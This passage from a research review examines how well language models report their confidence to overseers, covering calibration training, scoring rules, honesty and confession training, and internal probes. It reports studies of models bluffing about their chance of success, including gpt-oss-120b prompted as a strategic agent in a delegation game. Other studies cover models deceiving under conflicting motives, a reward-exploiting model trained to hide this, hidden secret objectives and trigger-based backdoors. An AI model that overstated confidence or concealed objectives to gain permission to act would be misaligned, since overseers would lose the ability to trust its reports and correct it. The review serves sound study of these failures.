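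Training on 15,000 mathematics problems gave similar results. Calibration error was lower with RLCR than with the usual reward, both on mathematics (0.10 against 0.26) and on other subjects (0.25 against 0.49). Accuracy was almost the same on mathematics (72.7% against 72.9%) and slightly lower on other subjects (50.9% against 52.5%). A variant first trained on 500 examples of self-criticism, written by the larger model DeepSeek-R1, had a calibration error of 0.18 on other subjects, but its accuracy there fell to 43.8%.

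Most of the benefit came from the reward rather than the instruction to analyse uncertainty. Giving that instruction to the conventionally trained model reduced its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without the written analysis. This agrees with Matsnev's preference for training over prompting.

Developers might prefer to get the estimate from a different model than the one that acts. Damani and colleagues trained a second 7-billion-parameter model to read the first one's work and predict whether the answer was correct. On HotpotQA it did nearly as well as RLCR, with a calibration error of 0.07 and a ranking score of 0.66. On other subjects its ranking score fell to 0.58, against 0.68 for RLCR. One explanation they offer is that a model judging its own answer can use the representations that produced it, while the second model has only the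 text. That would be an advantage of asking the model itself, though they also suggest that training with reinforcement learning may have produced a more robust skill.

### When the same idea doesn't work

A proper scoring rule gives honest reports the best expected score, but training may still fail to produce them. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) apply the Brier score when a model is about to write its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. They multiply the probability the model gives each number by the squared error that number would have, then add up the results. They prove that this penalty is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right, for example 67 if the chance is two thirds.

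They trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA, then tested them on HotpotQA and four other question sets. The averages cover only the other four.

| Model | HotpotQA: error before | After | Other questions: error before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

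Qwen2.5-7B still had an error of 42 points on the kind of question it had trained on. Damani and colleagues started from another version of the same model, used the same scoring rule, and reduced the error to 3 points. The difference must come from the training procedure or the starting version, neither of which the theorem covers.

The choice of training examples can also ruin the result, as Cacioli (2026) found in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*. He preregistered the experiment and its criteria for failure. Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. Cacioli turned the number of correct answers into a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten, and trained the model to write that number. To avoid teaching it wrong answers, he kept only the 1,107 questions on which its most frequent answer was correct.

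The model got worse after training on the filtered questions. The ranking of its answers fell from 0.554 to 0.509, its accuracy fell by 7.6 points, and it still reported near-maximum confidence 98% of the time, much as before. The filter had removed the questions the model got wrong, and with them nearly all the examples of low confidence. Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, an unplanned change he describes as exploratory. The ranking rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on shuffled targets stayed at 0.501. On a different test, MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects, the ranking rose less, from 0.535 to 0.616.

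Even the repaired model gave almost only 5% or 95% as its confidence. It was right 77% of the time when it gave 95% and 22% of the time when it gave 5%. With the losses used earlier, an overseer who believed a report of 95% would expect to lose 1 whether they let the model act or took over, but letting it act would actually lose 4.6 on average. Cacioli had trained the model to copy targets, most of which were 5% or 95%, and hadn't scored its reports against outcomes. The model's Brier penalty would have been lower if it had given 77% instead of 95% and 22% instead of 5%.

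### Questions that nobody scores

A scoring rule trains a model to report the probability that the checker will mark its action as a success. In the HotpotQA experiment, the checker compared strings of text, so it marked correct answers wrong when their wording differed from the answer key. A model trained on those marks should report less confidence whenever it expects its wording to differ from the key.

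That is harmless in a quiz, but it could matter a great deal for the payment system. In the earlier case, the model is 97% sure its change will pass the tests but only 80% sure that refunds will work. If developers score its confidence against the tests, honestly reporting 0.80 for refunds gives an expected penalty of 0.17² + 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.058, while reporting 0.97 gives 0.029. The scoring rule works correctly, but it rewards the model for predicting the tests. Friedl and colleagues' theorem about learnable mistakes describes the same failure for plain assertions.

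Asking for help creates another gap in the data, because developers don't learn how the model's own change would have turned out. In the example of 1,000 harder changes, an honest model asks about 130 and acts on the other 870, with a credence of 0.99 in each. If developers score only the 870, a model that reports 0.99 for every change does as well as one that can tell the two groups apart. Training on those scores would not reward the honest model for continuing to report 0.80 for the other 130. The missing examples are much like those that Cacioli's filter removed.

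The safe copy suggested earlier could fill this gap without a rerun of all 130 changes. Developers could finish a random tenth of them there and multiply each score by ten. On average, the total would be the same as if they had scored all 130. The choice has to be random, because a model that could escape a penalty by asking would have an incentive to misreport its confidence. The model would learn slowly, since every 1,000 changes would yield only about 13 results, including two or three failures. The copy must also produce failures that resemble real ones, which seems feasible for refunds. For the SmartVault, the owners would need a copy in which they could find out whether the diamond was a fake, and with such a copy they would hardly need the reporter.

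Friedl and colleagues point to a more basic difference between ELK and incentive design. Economists have long studied rules that give people a reason to reveal what they privately know. In a Vickrey auction, for example, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid what the object is worth to you. The auction works on bidders whose interests are already fixed, and the auctioneer has to actually hand over the object. Likewise, whoever uses a proper scoring rule has to award the score.

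A language model in use normally receives no reward for its answers, so solving ELK means finding a training method that makes the model aim to answer honestly even without a reward. Scoring can't guarantee this, because a model could state its own credence on the kinds of question that developers score and give the answer it predicts the overseer would give on the rest. Where developers keep learning the outcomes, they can keep scoring, and such a model has few chances to mislead them. For all other questions, they depend on how training on the first few thousand scored questions generalises.

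### How far trained honesty carries over

Researchers have studied this generalisation mostly in models that are trained to admit mistakes and misconduct. Their work is relevant to confidence because they also teach a model to be honest where people can check, then test it on something different.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, which reduced false agreement on sums by describing the evaluator in each prompt, also included an experiment on political writing. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on articles with progressive or conservative slants, each labelled with its slant, then asked for articles under a label it had not seen in training, "unbiased". Another language model judged 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% after the same training without labels and 82.0% for the original model. The labels prevented a little under half of the decline. The experiment concerned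 tone, and a model can write even-handedly without revealing anything it knows.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tested generalization to tasks less like the training data. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which the model answered a school-level question, rightly or wrongly, and then truthfully said whether its answer was correct. Afterwards they gave it long tasks whose instructions included a second, secret objective, such as indefinitely sharing the user's location with an outside address while planning a day trip, and told it to keep this objective confidential.

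When the researchers asked the original GPT-4.1 whether it had a hidden objective, it always denied having one. The trained model nearly always reported its hidden objective, and reported one in at most 1% of cases where it had none, for an F1 score of 0.98. Under further questioning, the trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none.

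Training on a few hundred admissions about school questions changed how the model behaved in tasks of up to 150 steps. But the secret was a sentence in the model's instructions, so the model only had to repeat it. A doubt about a refund may never have been put into words. Confessing also meant disobeying an instruction. After the same training, the model followed its developers' instructions over a user's conflicting ones 61% of the time, down from 72%. Some of the confessions may come from this drop in obedience, though Li and colleagues think it is unlikely to be the main cause. They didn't test objectives that a model had acquired in training.

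In a further experiment directly relevant to scoring against outcomes, they collected very hard questions on which GPT-4.1 reliably gave the same wrong answer, and so presumably believed it. Most of the transfer to hidden objectives disappeared when they trained the model to say that this answer was false, which was correct but contrary to its belief. Much of the transfer came back when they instead trained it to call the answer true.

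Honesty seems to generalize much more when a model is trained to say what it believes than when it is trained to say what is true. A scoring rule trains the model on what is true, so on questions where the model is confidently wrong, it teaches the model to report doubt it doesn't have. If confidence reports behave like admissions, this could make the model better calibrated on scored questions without making it more honest on others. That is a guess, since Li and colleagues didn't train or test stated confidence. Avoiding the problem would require targets based on the model's beliefs, perhaps taken from its internal signals, and such targets are hard to obtain.

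A model may also stay silent because an admission lowers its reward. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's researchers tried to remove this penalty in 2025. They trained models to write a separate *confession* after each answer, and rewarded its honesty independently of how well the model had done the task. The confessions missed little of the misbehaviour the researchers tested for. It is harder to reward a request for help separately from the task, because the request changes who does the task. Someone also has to judge whether a confession is honest, so the reward presumably depends on whether the judge can recognise the misbehaviour.

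Dietz and colleagues separate the two roles more completely. They train a small set of additional weights that stays switched off while the model works. When the model has finished, they switch these weights on, and it reviews its answer as an "honest persona" and marks it pass or fail. Since the extra weights play no part in producing the original answer, training them can't make the model's answers worse.

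The researchers recognised that if a person who saw only the answer could have written the training reviews, the persona might learn to simulate that person, because that would be the easiest thing to learn. They therefore had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, write the reviews after comparing answers to a neutral prompt with answers to a prompt designed to provoke misbehaviour. Someone who saw only one answer couldn't make that comparison.

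The main test used a version of Llama-3.3-70B that exploits a set of invented biases, for instance by mentioning countries' populations for no reason. Earlier training had also taught it never to admit this.

| Reviewer | Exploiting answers caught | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, without the persona | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The model with the honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% |

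The second row shows that a model with no information about the biases found almost half of the exploiting answers suspicious. The persona caught most of the others, and its reviews often named the bias. None of the training reviews mentioned these biases, so the persona couldn't have learned about them by imitating Claude. In another run, Dietz and colleagues left out all the training topics related to exploiting rewards, and overall accuracy stayed at 96%. They trained each version only once and reported the best of several prompts, but the gap between 46% and 97% is too large for that to explain.

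This is good evidence that training can bring out knowledge that the trainers didn't put in the examples. The evidence concerns knowledge the model could already express, since it could describe the biases in words, and conduct it seems to have recognised as an exploit. Sometimes the persona described the exploit accurately but argued that it was legitimate in that case and passed the answer, so an overseer who saw only the verdict would not have learned about the exploit.

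The persona also transferred well to most kinds of misconduct left out of its training, such as flattery or hidden goals. But it detected made-up statistics very poorly unless it had trained on them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model that flatters a user represents what it is doing as flattery, but a model may invent a figure without representing it as false. To catch this, the persona would have to distinguish remembering a number from producing one that sounds right. A model that decides when to ask for help has to make a very similar distinction about its own work.

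## Why a model might misstate its confidence

When the payment model writes 0.97 for changes that succeed only 70% of the time, there are three possible causes. The model may have no access to its own reliability, in which case 0.97 is an honest mistake. Training may have distorted how it expresses confidence, so that it writes 0.97 when its internal confidence is 0.80. Or it may misreport its confidence because doing so benefits it, for example when a high number gets it permission to act.

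If the model has no access to its own reliability, it has no doubt for the overseer to elicit, so the problem isn't one of latent knowledge. The model needs better self-knowledge, or the overseer needs an estimate from another source. If the model distorts its doubt in expressing it, or gains by misreporting it, the doubt exists but doesn't reach the overseer, so both are problems of eliciting latent knowledge. Distorted expression is easier to deal with, because an overseer with good records can correct for it as long as the distortion stays the same. A model that gains by misreporting can respond to the correction. If the overseer starts to demand a stated confidence of 0.99, for example, the model writes 0.99. A human simulator could arise either way, as a habit left over from training or because the model aims at approval and works out what will earn it.

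In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for all misleading outputs of language models. They call an output behavioural deception if it is a side effect of training, and strategic deception if the model selects it to advance an objective. For reports of uncertainty, their examples are "false confidence" and "feigned confidence", respectively. The same sentence can be either, so they look for evidence about the process that produced it. One test is to change the incentive and see whether the output changes.

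The table uses invented figures to show how that test would work for the payment model. In the last column, the overseer lets the model act only if it states a confidence of at least 0.95.

| Cause | Credence | Stated, nothing at stake | Stated, 0.95 needed to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access to its reliability | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Distorted expression | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Gain from misreporting | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

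The test can't show whether a model lacks access to its own credence or distorts it when expressing it. Distinguishing the two requires evidence about the credence itself. A change in the last column doesn't prove strategy either, since training may have left the model with a habit of sounding surer in settings where that was rewarded. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work that praising caution or praising confident brevity can change how often a model is confidently wrong, even when the tasks are equally hard.

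On simple factual questions, models often have information about how reliable their answers are. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked models from two families 100 trivia questions with nothing at stake. A correct answer received higher confidence than a wrong one about 95% of the time. That figure is based on only 17 errors. In six of them, all three further attempts supported the same wrong answer, so the model may have had no doubt to report.

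*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) found the reverse in four other model families, where correct answers received higher confidence than fabricated ones only 28% to 36% of the time. An overseer could beat chance by treating lower confidence as a sign of a correct answer, so the confidence reports carry some information about reliability, and a complete lack of it can't explain the result.

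### When the decision depends on the report

The Brier score rewards honesty if the model has nothing to gain or lose except the score. Suppose the model's credence is 0.70, and the overseer lets it act when it states a confidence of at least 0.95. As calculated earlier, stating 0.95 adds 0.0625 to the model's expected penalty. If permission to act is worth more than 0.0625 on the same scale, the model does better by overstating its confidence. It would then report 0.95 for every credence between 0.70 and 0.95.

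For a model in training, the value of permission to act is the extra reward the model gets by acting. If developers give 1 point for each change the model completes correctly and nothing for a change the overseer takes over, permission is worth 0.70 points to this model, eleven times the added penalty.

A model's stake in the outcome doesn't encourage it to misstate its confidence if that stake matches the overseer's. Suppose the model loses 20 points for an error and 1 for asking a question. At a credence of 0.70, it would lose 6 points on average by acting and 1 by asking, so it has no reason to claim a credence of 0.95. The incentive to overstate confidence comes from rewards for acting that leave out part of the harm from failing.

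Boutilier (2011) analysed this problem for human experts in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*. In his example, a mayor plans to hold a ceremony in the park, but will rent a banquet hall if rain is likely. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and so has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. Boutilier's remedy is a *compensation rule*, a payment that cancels the expert's stake in the decision, so that the expert's total reward again behaves like a proper scoring rule. In the payment example, the developers could give the model the same bonus for asking as for acting.

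To set the payment, the mayor has to know how much the forecaster cares about the hall. If she knows it only roughly, Boutilier can bound how far the forecaster will misreport and how much the mayor will lose, but can't guarantee an honest forecast. To offset a model's interests in the same way, developers would have to know what the trained model has come to pursue, but they know only what reward they gave it in training.

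*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) applies the same model to the oversight of AI agents and shows that the overseer's own decision rule creates the conflict. If permission is worth 0.0625 and the overseer approves each action with a probability equal to the stated confidence, the model's best report is its credence plus 0.03. The overseer could recover the credence by subtracting 0.03, but would still approve an action with a 0.70 chance of success about 73% of the time, which is far too often if errors are serious. A sharp threshold would sort the actions perfectly if the reports were honest, but it gives a model whose credence is just below the threshold a reason to overstate its confidence. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that whenever perfect sorting is possible, the overseer's best approval rule is never linear in the stated confidence.

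One remedy is to raise the confidence that the model must report to get permission to act, and accept that the reports will be false. Suppose the penalty is 3 for an error and 1 for asking a question, so the model should act only when its chance of success is above 0.67. If permission is worth 0.0625 to the model, the overseer should require a report of 0.92, which is 0.25 higher. The model then gains more from permission than it loses in accuracy by claiming 0.92 only if its credence is above 0.67. The overseer therefore approves exactly the right actions, even though a model with a credence of 0.70 reports 0.92.

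When the loss from an error is 20, the true threshold is 0.95. No report can be higher than 1, so the remedy works only if permission is worth at most 0.05² = 0.0025. It fails at a value of 0.0625, because every model with a credence above 0.75 would gain by claiming certainty. Developers could make the accuracy penalty at least 25 times heavier, but the gap between the true threshold and 1 would still be smallest when errors are most serious. The method also requires developers to score every report, including reports about actions that the model didn't take.

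### The Confidence Game

Many users can't score an agent and can only decide whether to rely on it again. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models this situation as a two-round game between a user and an AI agent.

In each round the user has a task, such as adding a feature to a program. She can do it herself, which takes effort but always works, or pay a smaller fee to the agent, which may fail. The agent knows whether the task is easy or hard for it, and reports either a high or a low chance of success. It collects the fee whenever the user delegates, even if it fails. In the experiments, a finished task is worth 1 to the user, her effort costs 0.50 and the fee is 0.10. The agent succeeds at 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones.

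| | User's average payoff | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| User does the task | 0.50 | 0 |
| Agent does an easy task | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Agent does a hard task | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The user wants to delegate only the easy tasks, and the agent gains from every task she delegates.

The user doesn't know what kind of agent she has. It may be honest and always report the truth, or strategic and report whatever earns it the most in fees over the two rounds. Its ability may also be high, with 80% of tasks easy for it, or low, with 20% easy. She starts with a probability for each possibility and updates it by Bayes' rule. As with requests for help, she finds out whether the agent would have succeeded only if she lets it try.

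An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing its own. Honest reporting by a strategic agent isn't part of any equilibrium in this game. In the last round, the agent has no future fees to protect, so it reports high if that will get the task. In the first round, one might expect its reputation to keep it honest. But suppose the user expected honesty from every agent. She would take every high report to mean an easy task, and would put any failure down to bad luck, since 15% of easy tasks fail. A false report would then cost the agent nothing, so it would make one. (The proof leaves out equilibria in which both sides do worse in the last round than they could in another equilibrium.)

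The user may delegate even though she expects some bluffing. Suppose she thinks the agent has a 50% chance of being honest and a 50% chance of having high ability, and she expects a strategic agent to report high confidence every time. Half of all tasks are easy, and another quarter are hard tasks that a strategic agent bluffs about. When the agent reports high confidence, the task is therefore easy two times in three, and the chance of success is 0.62. Delegating is worth 0.52 to her, slightly more than the 0.50 she would get alone. If the agent fails, her probability that it is honest drops from 50% to 13%.

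How much a strategic agent over-reports depends on how a failure would affect its reputation. If the user would still trust it after a failure, it bluffs about every hard task. If a failure would end her trust, as in the example, it compares the two fees. A bluff earns the first fee for certain but loses the second with a probability of 0.85, so the agent bluffs about every hard task if it gives the first fee more than 0.85 times the weight of the second, or more than 46% of the total weight.

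A more patient agent bluffs on only some hard tasks. It can't stop bluffing entirely, because the user would then go back to treating failures as bad luck, and the agent could again bluff without penalty. Across the beliefs that Arghal and colleagues tested, such an agent bluffed on 14% to 93% of hard tasks in equilibrium. Some users trust the agent so little that they would stop delegating even after a success. With them, the agent bluffs every time if it values the first fee above the second. A user with even less trust won't delegate if she expects every strategic agent to bluff.

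Under-reporting requires more unusual conditions than over-reporting. A strategic agent can benefit from reporting low confidence on an easy task only if the low report makes the user no less likely to delegate. Honest agents always report high confidence on easy tasks, so the user can take low confidence as a sign of an easy task and high confidence as a sign of a hard one only if she believes that strategic agents outnumber honest ones. In the equilibria where this happens, the strategic agent reports low confidence on every easy task and high confidence on some hard ones, so it also over-reports.

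### A model that knows its chance of success

Arghal and colleagues then gave the agent's part to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. In the prompt, they told the model that it was strategic and had high ability. They also gave it the payoffs, the user's beliefs, and its true chance of success, which was either 0.85 or 0.15. It could report either number. The model didn't have to estimate anything, so poor self-knowledge can't explain a false report. The researchers paired each of 25 combinations of beliefs with four weights on the first fee, and presented each of the resulting 100 situations 20 times with an easy task and 20 times with a hard one.

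The model reported a high chance of success on 56% of the hard tasks and 98% of the easy ones. The table compares the rate on hard tasks with the equilibrium.

| Would the user's trust survive a failure? | Weight on first fee: 5% | 25% | 45% | 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes: model | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% |
| Yes: equilibrium | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No: model | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% |
| No: equilibrium (average) | 57% | 57% | 57% | 100% |

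The model bluffed less than the theory predicts when its reputation was safe, apparently because it misjudged its payoffs. It was also prompted to estimate its earnings from each report. When the user would certainly have delegated after a high report, the model put the chance of delegation at 68% on average. When it would certainly have collected the second fee, it expected less than half of that fee. Its choices were sensible given these mistaken expectations, since it chose the report with the higher expected payoff by its own estimates in 95% of the cases where there was one.

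The *gains from delegation* are what a user would gain by having an honest agent instead of doing everything herself. A user who believed this model's reports would lose 68% of those gains. She gains 0.25 on each easy task with an honest agent but loses 0.45 on each hard task she hands over because of a bluff, so one successful bluff cancels the gains from almost two easy tasks. If all the agents were strategic and had high ability, she would lose 36% of the gains. If they all had low ability, she would lose 562% and be far better off without an agent.

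Arghal and colleagues calculate that most of the 68% loss (71% of it) remains even if the user knows exactly how often the agent bluffs, because she can no longer tell from a high report which tasks are easy. The 68% figure depends heavily on the assumption that every strategic agent bluffs throughout the second round, where two thirds of the loss arises. The researchers measured the model's reports only in the first round.

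In a second experiment, the model had to judge its own chances of being right. It answered 478 multiple-choice mathematics questions, some of them several times. It did this once when simply asked for an answer and a confidence, and once as the agent in the first round of the game.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Accuracy | 73% | 67% |
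| Overconfidence | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Confidence when right minus confidence when wrong | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Accuracy when confidence was 0.90 or more | 87% | 74% |

Overconfidence doubled, but nearly two thirds of the increase came from worse answers and the rest from higher confidence. The researchers tried several variations of the prompt but couldn't find out why accuracy fell. The reports also became less informative, which is better evidence of misreporting than the rise in overconfidence. In the game, 56% of reports were exactly 1.0, and the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers halved. An overseer who let the model act whenever it stated at least 0.90 confidence would have seen about the same average confidence in both conditions, but would have let through twice as many errors in the game.

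### From a prompted payoff to deployed models

The prompt in these experiments includes the words "You are STRATEGIC", a statement that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth, and an instruction to maximise payoff. A model that follows these instructions well would bluff. The result shows that a model with an accurate estimate of its chances can misreport them in a fairly calculated way, but it doesn't show that deployed models have an objective that would lead them to do so.

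The wording of the prompt also mattered more than the payoffs. Raising the weight on the first fee from 5% to 65% increased bluffing by 15 percentage points, while the bluffing rate ranged from 56% to 86% across five prompts with the same payoffs. Across all the prompts Arghal and colleagues tried, the user's loss ranged from 68% to 85%. They reported their main results for the prompt that produced the least bluffing. All of these results come from one model, so the exact rates are weak evidence about other models.

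Deployed models are not paid a fee for each task, but Arghal and colleagues argue that the objective could arise without anyone designing it, because training on human feedback has led to manipulation and flattery in other experiments. That seems plausible, but such training could also raise stated confidence without giving the model any aim. If people rate confident answers more highly, gradient descent will favour confident wording whether or not the model represents what the user will do with it. The overseer would then have to deal with distorted statements of confidence. A model that had learned to seek permission to act would be harder to correct, and it could bluff more skilfully than gpt-oss-120b did, because many rounds of training would have taught it how users actually respond.

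Models also change their answers under pressure even when nobody has given them a role or a payoff. *Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) tested small open models on puzzles in which the stated evidence fixes the exact probability of each answer. Qwen2.5-7B got 98% of them right, but when a user then pressed it to change its answer without offering evidence, it did so 77% of the time. Changing the style or the user's prestige had no effect.

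Yang and Yeung think this is a failure of reporting and that the model's belief stays intact. They copied activations from a run without the pressure into the late layers of a run with it, and the model went back to its original answer. The experiment locates the point where the model settles on an answer. It is weaker evidence that the belief survived under pressure, because the copied activations came from the run without pressure. The corresponding intervention on confidence moved the stated figure by only 0.05.

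### Belief and commitment

"How confident are you?" can mean "How likely is this to be true?" or "How firmly do you stand by it?" A sincere speaker would usually give similar answers to both. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked the two questions separately to find out whether the answers diverge when a model misleads.

After each answer, the model rated its *belief*, how likely the answer was to be factually correct, and its *commitment*, how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged. The main experiments used three open-weight models and three sets of scenarios. Some prompts told the model to give a false answer. Others put it in situations with conflicting motives, where it sometimes misled people without being told to. Asad and colleagues call this *emergent* deception. Another language model read the reasoning and answer in each response and judged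 whether the response was deceptive.

In one set of scenarios, Qwen3-32B rated its belief that its deliberately false answers were true and its commitment to standing by them. When the prompt told it to seem honest, belief averaged 0.07 and commitment 0.44. When the prompt also told it to report the highest confidence it could justify, commitment rose to 0.85 while belief stayed low, at 0.05. An overseer who saw only the commitment ratings would have been badly misled, but the belief ratings would have warned them that the answers were probably false.

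In the emergent cases too, Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.7-Flash stated much lower belief in their deceptive answers than in their other answers, while commitment fell less. Low belief was therefore a useful sign of deception. Asad and colleagues measured how often a deceptive answer received lower belief than a non-deceptive one, where 0.50 is chance. The best score was 0.99 when they included the instructed lies, though differences between the prompts may explain some of that. For emergent deception, the best score was 0.89, and the four main comparisons ranged from 0.72 to 0.88. Commitment was a weaker sign, with scores of 0.73 and 0.72 for Qwen3-32B, compared with 0.88 and 0.86 for belief.

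These results look more hopeful for ELK than those of the Confidence Game, since a model that was misleading someone would often admit it when asked directly. This may be because the agent in the game earned its fee through the confidence it reported, while nothing depended on the stated belief in the study by Asad and colleagues. If overseers began to use that belief to decide which actions to allow, the model would have a stake in its answer, as in the scoring example, and might stop being candid. The deception label was also based partly on the model's written reasoning, so in some cases the doubt was probably already visible there.

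Human annotators compared pairs of deceptive answers without seeing their commitment ratings. In 78% of pairs, they said they would be more likely to follow the answer with the higher commitment. Training a model on such choices would reward commitment regardless of what the model believed. Asad and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B to prefer unethical options, using examples that didn't mention confidence. Its commitment to deceptive answers rose by about 0.10 on two sets of scenarios it hadn't trained on, while its stated belief hardly changed.

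Some models trained directly on false answers reported high belief in them, so their stated belief did not work as a warning. These models answered yes-or-no questions correctly unless the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name, which made them give the opposite answer. Versions of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen2.5-72B stated an average belief of 0.84 and 0.87, respectively, in these false answers. For the Qwen version, stated belief, commitment and token probabilities were all little better than chance at separating false answers from true ones.

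Asad and colleagues write that these models behave as though they believe the false answers, but caution that a stated belief isn't a verified internal one. Without the trigger, the same models answered at least 90% of the questions correctly, so the network still contained the right answers. Training may have changed what the model believes when the trigger is present, or it may have taught the model to give a false answer and a matching false report of its belief. The model's stated confidence would look the same in both cases, but in the second it has latent knowledge that a direct question doesn't elicit.

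## What models' internal states show about their confidence

A model's activations might show whether it contains a better estimate than the one it states, which its answers can't show. Researchers with an open-weight model can record every number the network computes, look for a signal that predicts its mistakes, usually with a probe, and compare that signal with the model's stated confidence.

### How to build a confidence probe

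The basic recipe has four steps.

1. Give the model several thousand questions with known answers. Record its activations for each question at one layer and one place in the text, such as the last word before the answer. In a model with about 8 billion parameters, this gives a few thousand numbers per question.
2. Label each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Alternatively, have the model answer each question many times and use the share of right answers as the label.
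3. Fit a linear map. Each activation gets a weight, and a fitting procedure adjusts the weights until the weighted sum predicts the labels as well as possible.
4. Test the probe on questions that played no part in the fitting.

For labels of 0 and 1, researchers usually convert the weighted sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. Suppose a payment model had only two activations, and fitting gave them weights of 1.5 and −2, with b = 0.3. If a new change produced activations of 0.8 and 0.2, the sum would be 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.1, and the probe would give the change a 0.75 chance of success.

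A probe with thousands of weights can fit the training questions by coincidence. *Ridge regression* reduces this risk by adding a penalty for large weights to the squared error. Researchers should also choose the layer using a third set of questions, because if they pick the best of thirty layers on the test questions, it will look better than it is. As further checks, Ghosh and colleagues refitted their probes to shuffled labels and tried to predict from the input layer at the last word of the prompt, which contains nothing specific to the question. In one combination of model and test, the input-layer probe scored 0.634 when it should have been close to 0.5, so they dropped that combination.

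### The gap between the probe and the stated number

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, built probes for two reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They trained each probe on 10,000 questions from the trivia set TriviaQA, applying it to the model's hidden state between the end of the reasoning and the answer. They tested each probe on 1,000 questions from each of four sets, with ten answers per question. The results for Qwen3-14B follow.

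| Question set | Accuracy | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The probe's errors were still small on the last three sets, although it had seen no examples from them. On EntityQuestions it was also better at ranking right answers above wrong ones (0.91 against 0.81). Its result on SimpleQA is less impressive than it looks, because a model that assigned 0% confidence to every answer would have had a calibration error of about 0.066 there, slightly lower than the probe's.

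*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* builds a probe for an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast future events from news articles, and tests the probe on 3,020 forecasts. The probe had a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. Most of the error in the stated probabilities was overconfidence at high probabilities, where forecasts with a stated probability of 0.93 were right 70% of the time.

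The two signals ranked the forecasts about equally well, though, scoring 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for the stated probability. An overseer with good records could have corrected the stated probabilities, reading "0.93" as 0.70, and done about as well without a probe. The comparison also slightly favors the probe, because the researchers fitted it to outcomes but didn't fit the stated probabilities. The correction would have been less useful on questions from later Al Jazeera stories, where the stated probabilities' ranking score fell to 0.587. The probe's calibration error also rose on those questions, to 0.140, compared with 0.178 for the stated probabilities.

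The same researchers found larger gaps in two unmodified models. The probe's error was 0.054 against 0.287 in GLM-4.7-Flash, and 0.102 against 0.255 in GLM-4.5-Air. The probes also ranked better by about 0.1. But some of the reasoning given to the probes already contained an answer or a probability. Without those cases, the ranking advantage remained for GLM-4.5-Air but could have been due to chance for GLM-4.7-Flash.

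Training can close part of the gap. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to state calibrated confidence in mathematics and then rescaled those confidence levels, the error on new competition problems was 0.125, slightly lower than the probe's 0.143. The probe still ranked answers better than any other signal they tried (0.93 against 0.87).

Xi and colleagues replaced the confidence stated in the model's written answers with their probe's estimate, then trained a fresh copy of the model on the edited answers. For example, when asked which city was the first in Britain to be a European City of Culture, the model had answered "York" with a confidence of 85. The right answer was Glasgow. The probe gave 0.665, so they changed the confidence to 66. After this training, the model's calibration error on new question sets fell from 0.542 to 0.113. Training on labels based on how often the model was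 right gave worse calibration, even though those labels estimated its accuracy better than the probe did. Xi and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to state information its activations already encode, but can only memorise information they don't encode.

That fits what *Spilling the Beans* found about admissions, that honesty carried over better when training matched what the model believed. The effect would be the same only if the probe's output is close to the model's credence.

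### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied the geometry of a model's activations to find out why the model doesn't state more accurate confidence if its activations predict its mistakes. One prompt asked the model only to solve a problem, another asked it only to rate its chance of solving it, and a joint prompt asked for both. They fitted one ridge probe to the model's accuracy over 50 attempts at each problem, and another to the confidence it stated.

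Both probes worked on held-out questions. R² measures their fit as the share of the variation between questions that a probe accounts for. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. In Qwen2.5-7B, R² reached 0.55 for accuracy and 0.85 for stated confidence.

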